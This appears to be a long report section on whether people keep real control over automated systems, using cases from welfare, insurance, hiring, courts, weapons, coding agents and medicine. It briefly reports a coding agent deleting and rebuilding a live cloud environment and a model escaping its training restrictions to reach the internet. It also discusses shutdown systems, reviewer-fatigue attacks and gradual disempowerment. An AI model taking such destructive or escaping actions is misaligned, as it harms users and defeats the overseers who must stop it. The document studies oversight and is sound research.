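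Counsellors had little time to disagree with the software. In 2014 there was on average one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. The national average that December was 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per interview question. A counsellor who changed a profile also had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

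The override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they could shape the result before the program calculated it. The form listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and homelessness wasn't one of them. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or a lack of job-search skills, or make sure the person ended up in the third profile regardless of the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as ways of working around the system without openly correcting it.

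Counsellors therefore kept some practical control, but it was hard for anyone to check how they used it. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked. A homeless person placed in the third profile would usually get no help. In many areas the computer's result effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool used. The government then moved to abolish the tool by December 2019.

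### Insurance doctors in the United States

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

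Cigna's PxDx system checks each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which the company considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system proposes a refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. Former employees said the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

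The figures come from internal documents, including a spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each director had handled. One director had refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. But the reporters could not determine what share of claims the system approved, and no published figure shows how often a director rejected a proposed refusal.

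Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said its doctors could not reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no one was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment.

The system's economics make careful review unlikely. According to former executives, an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If a doctor's review had cost even $200 per claim, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings.

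Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

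Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some of the patients pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

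In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". The label matters little for practical control, because a fixed list can settle an outcome as completely as a machine-learning model can.

By August 2026 two of the six named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent a wider class, with further filings on that question due by March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

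UnitedHealth faces a similar dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the tool's prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If the report is right, staff could disagree with the tool only by missing a target. UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that its medical directors base them on the rules of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

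Families who sued the company in Minnesota allege that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten refusals that patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The appealed refusals are probably among the least justified, so the 90% can't be the error rate for all refusals. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The disputes over these insurers helped prompt the state laws on medical review described earlier.

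### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme often had no human reviewer. From 2015, the welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person failed to explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system then calculates that the department overpaid her.

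Before Robodebt, an officer usually asked the employer for payslips. Robodebt made the benefit recipient responsible for finding them, sometimes years later. That allowed the department to increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The department's head still had legal authority over the decisions, but most of the human checking had stopped.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, and that the department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Officials had publicly defended averaging as a long-standing practice. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the government approved the scheme, rejected the Commission's findings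 against him.

From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal outside the department used their power to overturn several debts based on averaging. The department didn't challenge those rulings but kept its general practice, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated that way was invalid. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. It settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

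### Recruiters in the United Kingdom

The ICO published a report on automated recruitment on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, it drew on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of the employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates themselves. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to fully automate decisions.

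The problem was mainly with rejections, because managers gave most of their attention to high scorers and often seemed unlikely to open low scorers' applications. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, although the manager clicked the button for each one. An unsuccessful applicant may therefore get a solely automated decision while a successful applicant for the same job gets a human one.

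This is understandable when the volume is so high. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take one person more than 800 hours. A manager can also fill the 100 places from the top of the list, and will never learn whether someone near the bottom would have been better.

The report gives no override rates or review times, doesn't name the employers, and doesn't examine what happened to applicants. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical. Still, the report casts doubt on what organisations say about their own oversight. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did significant checking. Many of the employers in the recruitment report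 would presumably have said the same.

### Judges and child-welfare workers who disagreed

American judges can usually depart from risk scores, and many do. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges sentencing people for certain non-violent crimes see a score that predicts reoffending. A low score comes with a recommendation to avoid prison or jail. The scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. But judges still used their discretion, and seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

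Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend and so get higher scores. This leniency may look like a mistake when judged only as a prediction, but it may have served an aim that the score left out. A sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk, and many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do.

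Bail is a better test, because the judge's task is closer to prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Misconduct before trial is visible only among defendants whom judges release, so the researchers used differences between judges who handled similar cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The judges had practical control, but the study found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

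The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it didn't have, and to react less to striking events. An average for the whole court would hide this difference between judges, and a rule that let all of them or none of them override the algorithm wouldn't account for it.

Allegheny County's child-welfare tool uses public records about the family to give each report of abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20. Screeners decide which reports the county should investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

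For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. They report that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. Green concludes from the wider research that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, but Allegheny is at least a partial exception.

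However, even a correctly calculated score may be wrong about the child. The study shows that screeners resisted faults in the calculation, but it doesn't show that they would notice a fault in the tool's design. Some evidence suggests that their disagreements with the tool also made outcomes more equal. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 points. County officials called this research hypothetical and said that staff could always override the tool. A smaller gap also doesn't by itself show that the right families were investigated.

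### Workload, evidence, cost and standing

| People with the final word | Time or workload | Evidence besides the output | Cost of disagreeing | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish counsellors | About 5 minutes per interview | The interview itself | Written reason, recorded change | Overrode 0.58% of results, but also shaped the inputs |
| Cigna's medical directors | Reportedly 1.2 seconds per refusal | Patient files, reportedly unopened | Having to open and assess the file | Reportedly signed refusals in batches |
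| UnitedHealth's staff | Unknown | Patients' records | Reportedly, missing a target | Disputed |
| UK hiring managers | Often very many applications | Applications and answers | Extra reading | Often rejected low scorers with little or no review |
| US judges | Bail hearings often last minutes | Case file and hearing | Usually a brief reason at most | Departed often, with mixed results |
| Allegheny screeners | Unknown | The caller's account and county records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Resisted wrong scores more than correct ones |

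Robodebt is missing from the table because it had largely removed the reviewer. The other cases are not a representative sample. Several became known because something had gone wrong, and an office where review works well is less likely to attract a reporter or a lawsuit. The conditions also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. But it covers only one system, so it can't show how much each would matter elsewhere.

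Workload affects control in the simplest way, because nobody can read a medical file in ten seconds. Polish staff named lack of time as their main reason for not overriding the system, though bail judges often have only minutes and still disagree with theirs. But lack of time can itself be a result of the employer's choices. Cigna's directors had so little time per claim because the company had built a process that didn't need them to read the files. One of the designers of that process, PxDx, told reporters that reviewing each refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. More time might have achieved little unless the company also wanted the directors to use it.

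The evidence is stronger that the effort or risk of disagreeing is a cause, because some of it comes from comparisons in which little else changed, such as Beck and colleagues' experiment with more laborious corrections and Kentucky's recommendation against money bail. The Polish counsellors' own accounts also support this explanation. Yet Allegheny's screeners rejected wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, so a moderate obstacle does not necessarily stop people who have good grounds to object. A supervisor who listens may make objecting safer than it was in Poland, where staff feared repercussions.

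Whether people use their control well seems to depend most on having independent evidence. The Allegheny screeners heard what the caller said, which the tool did not take into account, and could look up the family's records themselves. Without such evidence, they could hardly have known which scores were wrong. The bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used information it lacked. But access to such evidence is not enough. Polish counsellors had the person in front of them, and most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm despite having the case file and the defendant's hearing.

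Professional standing has the weakest support as an explanation for why some people resist automated outputs. Judges are hard to dismiss and used to giving their own reasons, which may help explain why they depart from scores so often. But Cigna's directors were licensed doctors, and one who had been a medical director there for over 30 years refused more than 63,000 PxDx claims in two months. The Allegheny screeners had much less status, yet they noticed when the score was wrong.

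## Can people take control back when they need to?

A benefits officer who approves nearly everything a system recommends could still be valuable if she stepped in when it went badly wrong. Laws and contracts often give people in her position the right to reject an output, suspend the system or switch it off. To use that right, she has to notice the problem, act before the harm happens, and have another way to get the work done. The system's speed, the number of decisions and lost skill can each prevent this, even though she still has formal authority.

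### Decisions that happen too fast

Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile will arrive in 83 seconds, and at 700 metres per second in 36. Navies therefore use weapons such as the American Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic mode. The crew can still stop it, but their main decision is when to turn that mode on.

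A veto can fail even when there is time to use it, if the operators have little evidence that the system is wrong. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They were also missing some communications equipment, so they had a poorer picture of what else was in the air.

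In a bombing campaign, the deadline for approving a target often comes from the organisation rather than from an incoming missile. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from checking a sample of several hundred that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

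The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have no review logs that could settle the dispute. If the officers' account is accurate, the review could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian with the same name as a militant. The officers described pressure to produce more targets, so the 20-second reviews would have been a matter of policy, much like the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal.

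Campaigners and many governments want international rules to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013 to exclude arrangements in which someone merely presses a button when a computer tells them to. States have never agreed on a definition, although most versions require the user to understand the weapon, know enough about the target and surroundings, and be able to intervene in time. (Philosophers have since built a theory of responsibility on the phrase, which belongs with the arguments for keeping people in charge.)

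The United States prefers a looser standard. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the operator does not need manual control. A commander can exercise judgement in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. This suits the Phalanx, since a crew that had to approve every shot might fire too late. But conditions may change after the commander decides, and the directive leaves open how much human intervention is appropriate after that point.

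On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

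The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on other autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might not cover a system like Lavender. The US defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The officers said that people approved Lavender's targets before the air force bombed them.

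### Too many requests to read

Users of AI agents can usually take as long as they like to answer a permission request, but they may get hundreds. As described earlier, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command, and paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that a vendor had planted. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the assistant not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

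*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they don't necessarily show that people trust the agent. Refusing a command may also have little effect, because the agent will often look for another way to reach the same goal.

A careful user may also learn little from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some cases involved both). One example is a request to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and the user can't find out what it does by studying the request for longer.

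Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default. In its test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands the testers had seen (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. People who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than these testers, who had to answer a long series of mostly routine ones.

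Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to one or the other, and the company was evaluating its own product, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

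Under the new default, the user moves from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop"). She keeps her formal authority because she can watch, interrupt, add rules or switch back to manual approval. But in an ordinary session, the vendor's software now determines which actions she has to consider. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that users must often choose between repeated approval and an automated review they can't see into (cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

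Many users had already made a similar move on their own. Anthropic's February 2026 study, mentioned earlier, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but they still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

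Interrupting an automated system works best when its actions are slow or reversible. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access permissions rather than the AI. Either way, stopping the agent would not have undone the deletion.

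The requests people examine seem to be the ones that give them something to disagree with. Claude Code's users, for example, reject plans much more often than commands. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms are moving beyond simple approval towards methods such as reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting an agent mid-task. The paper also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

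### The power to stop everything

Someone who can't follow each action an automated system takes may still be able to stop it entirely. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system covers every research job that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a system called Control Room stops running jobs. Each job receives an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that ID still has permission. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request, and the job's later requests for output fail. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If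 Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so jobs stop rather than run unsupervised.

This is a strong way to stop a job because it doesn't rely on the job to stop itself. But the 35 seconds cover only the time after someone decides to stop it, and an incident at OpenAI two months earlier shows how long that decision can take. During training, a model got through a gap in its restrictions and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Someone had to shut the run down by hand, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that this happened only about two and a half hours later.

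OpenAI explained that the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that none was needed, which would be automation bias in the people responsible for stopping the run. Control Room fixes the missing automatic stop, but people may still hesitate to act on alerts that no automatic rule covers.

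A research job is also unusually easy to stop, since stopping it mainly wastes time and computing. When a hospital, an airline or a benefits office stops its software, somebody has to do the work instead.

### Whether the person can still do the job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to operators of industrial plants and aircraft when machines take over most of the control. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest. Operators must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. They therefore get the hardest cases and lose the routine ones that kept them in practice.

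Bainbridge distinguished several kinds of loss. Physical skill declines without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be clumsy when she takes over. Knowledge that she rarely uses becomes harder to recall. She also needs to know the current state of the process, which someone controlling it by hand already knows. Bainbridge noted that plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency doesn't allow time for this.

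The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors will lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. An employer who buys a reliable system to save on skilled staff has a strong incentive to spend less on training.

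A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill among doctors. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

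| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, all unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it was still lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who had grown used to the AI's prompts were less attentive without them.

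The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Critics pointed out that the centres' total in the study rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Either they lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as a change in patients, reduced detection both with and without AI. A trial could separate these explanations by giving AI to some doctors and not others, and later testing all of them without it.

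Pilots have worked with automation for longer, and some of their skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. These mental tasks are closer to the work of an official who reviews automated decisions, and she may lose the ability to work out the right answer even though she can still reject the system's.

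### When the manual office no longer exists

Even a skilled officer can't replace a system alone. Suppose the benefits office receives 2,000 claims a day and a proper manual decision takes 24 minutes. Without the software, the office would need 800 hours of work a day, or 100 officers, but it employs only one. The head of the department has the right to switch the system off at any time, but doing so would leave nearly 2,000 people waiting for a decision by the next morning.

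Hiring 99 officers would solve only part of the problem. If the experienced staff have left, nobody can train the new ones. The claim form may now collect only what the software uses, so the files would lack evidence a person would want, and the written procedure may be years out of date. The office also can no longer tell whether the system has got worse, because it has no recent human decisions to compare with the software's.

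In May 2021, criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals returned to paper and cancelled many appointments, and the service needed about four months to recover all its servers. The hospitals could keep treating patients because their doctors and nurses still made the medical decisions. Switching to paper would not have helped much if software had also been making those decisions.

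Dependence can also discourage an organisation from looking for reasons to intervene. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think its use creates certain risks. An office that can't function without the system will be slow to reach that conclusion, and a regulator will hesitate to order a shutdown that would stop everyone's payments.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that such failures are hard to correct because a system can produce errors and also weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them. The paper is a perspective piece without new data. Bollinger and colleagues similarly conclude from 14 expert interviews that as agents prove useful, operators review them less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant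 to give. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but the pattern is consistent with the rising share of Claude Code sessions that run without approvals.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument to whole societies. They observe that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, the institutions can carry on without human cooperation, and people lose the leverage they had from being needed, which never depended on law. They might still vote and own shares, but those rights would have less effect on what happens.

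This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Each company or government replaces people because its competitors do, and those that hold back fall behind. Changes in one area reinforce changes in another, as when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become permanent, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. The evidence from hospitals and offices bears mainly on the early steps, in which particular people and organisations become unable to do without a system. It is much weaker evidence of whether a whole society would be unable to reverse course.

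Critics doubt several of the later steps. One reply is that if AI systems reliably serve their users, people could ask them for warnings and for help organising a response. The objection is serious because Kulveit and colleagues' argument assumes that very capable systems will be available for nearly every task except this one. They could answer that a warning doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A manager may know that her firm is losing its skilled staff and still be unable to afford to keep them if rival firms don't keep theirs.

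People might also keep their power through ownership, as retired shareholders do now. That depends on courts and governments still enforcing their property rights, which is itself in question. Some people would probably also own or direct far more of the AI than others, and the danger would then be better described as a few people ruling the rest than as humanity losing control.

States that live on oil revenue provide only a rough historical test. They depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, and some political scientists have found that oil makes them less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a government's loss of dependence on its taxpayers, although Norway still needs people to run its ministries,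 police and army.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to adapt, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. On that view, people will keep power even as they hand over tasks. But supervising AI gives people practical control only if they can tell when the system is wrong and can do something about it. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were also supervising AI.

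## How does a professional's standard of care change when a machine does the task better?

If a doctor rejects a machine's diagnosis and the patient comes to harm, the patient can sue her for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that causes injury. The court will measure her conduct against a standard of care, which better technology can raise. If following the machine becomes the standard, she still has the right to disagree with it but takes a legal risk whenever she does.

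### How technology moves the standard

A patient who sues must show that the doctor probably fell below the standard of care and that this probably caused the injury. A bad outcome isn't enough, because careful doctors make mistakes too. For much of the 20th century, American courts based the medical standard on professional custom, so a doctor who did what competent colleagues did had a strong defence.

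In other trades, following custom gave less protection against a finding of negligence. In March 1928 two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them, including the *T.J. Hooper*, had no working radios, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Coastal tugs did not customarily carry radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand ruled that going without one was negligent. A suitable set was cheap, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

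In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. A precaution is due if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied similar reasoning to medicine. Barbara Helling was 32 when her ophthalmologists discovered that glaucoma had damaged her sight. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 had it. The Supreme Court of Washington held that her doctors should have tested her anyway, since the pressure test was simple and cheap.

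Suppose losing one's sight is valued as a $1 million loss. P × L is then $40 per patient, so reasonable care requires a $10 test. The burden, B, also includes false alarms. If 2% of patients fail the test without having glaucoma, and each needs $500 of further examinations, false alarms add $10 per patient and B doubles to $20. Reasonable care still requires the test, but if the test had been less accurate or the disease rarer, the profession's custom of not testing could have been reasonable.

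*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) reports that no other court followed *Helling* directly, but that many American courts have since moved away from custom. By 2009, courts in almost half the states asked what a reasonable doctor would do rather than what most doctors did. A new device can become compulsory quickly. Automated defibrillators became the standard for emergency crews in 1988, about ten years after the first clinical reports.

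Courts can also favour a device too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats would halve deaths during labour. Later studies undermined that prediction, but Froomkin and colleagues note that the malpractice verdicts continued.

English courts still start from professional opinion when they judge medical negligence. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that under *Bolam* (1957) a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a practice that new technology has made indefensible.

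### Does a better machine become compulsory?

Froomkin and colleagues predict that malpractice law will require hospitals to use a diagnostic machine once it is measurably better than doctors. They expect that doctors will then be afraid to override it and that hospitals will employ fewer doctors. Eventually there may be too little human skill and fresh data to check or improve the machine, so the rule could harm the patients it was meant to protect.

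Froomkin and colleagues argue that using the machine will become compulsory, partly because hospitals can adopt it easily. A new implant or operation brings its own dangers and requires training, which gives a cautious doctor a reason to wait. Diagnostic software can run on a distant computer and needs only the patient's data, so B, the burden of taking a precaution in Hand's formula, is small. At first the best care may be a doctor and a machine together. But if the machine does as well alone, they expect that using it alone will satisfy the standard of care.

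Machines already do better than doctors on some tests. Berz cites a 2025 report in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies correctly, while experienced physicians' accuracy was less than a quarter of that. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a later study, published in *Science*, that compared the system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%, so the system's lead doesn't depend entirely on rare diseases. But real patients, unlike simulated ones, may arrive confused or leave out important details, and a generalist would normally consult a specialist about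 a baffling case.

Berz argues that results like these cannot create a legal duty by themselves. On her account of English law, a doctor has a duty to use a diagnostic tool only if regulators have approved it and a body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for the health service in England, has endorsed it. Doctors must also have enough information about the tool's purpose, data and limits to judge when it is suitable. A doctor who then doesn't use the tool has to explain why. The doctor might say that it was unavailable, that the patient refused, or that it was not designed for patients like this one, but general unease would not be enough.

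A doctor has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if she can understand, in clinical terms, why the machine produced it. Even then, rejecting it isn't automatically negligent, but she needs a reasoned explanation. Following a result that contradicts the patient's symptoms may also be negligent.

One of Berz's reasons is that a good average can hide poor performance for some patients, such as minorities who rarely appear in the training data. She cites research in which machine-learning models for hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A doctor who cannot estimate the risk for her particular patient has no reliable value for P in Hand's formula.

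Berz also argues that a machine that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor in question. This argument helps an exceptionally good doctor but can't excuse a poor one, because negligence law holds everyone in a specialty to the same minimum standard.

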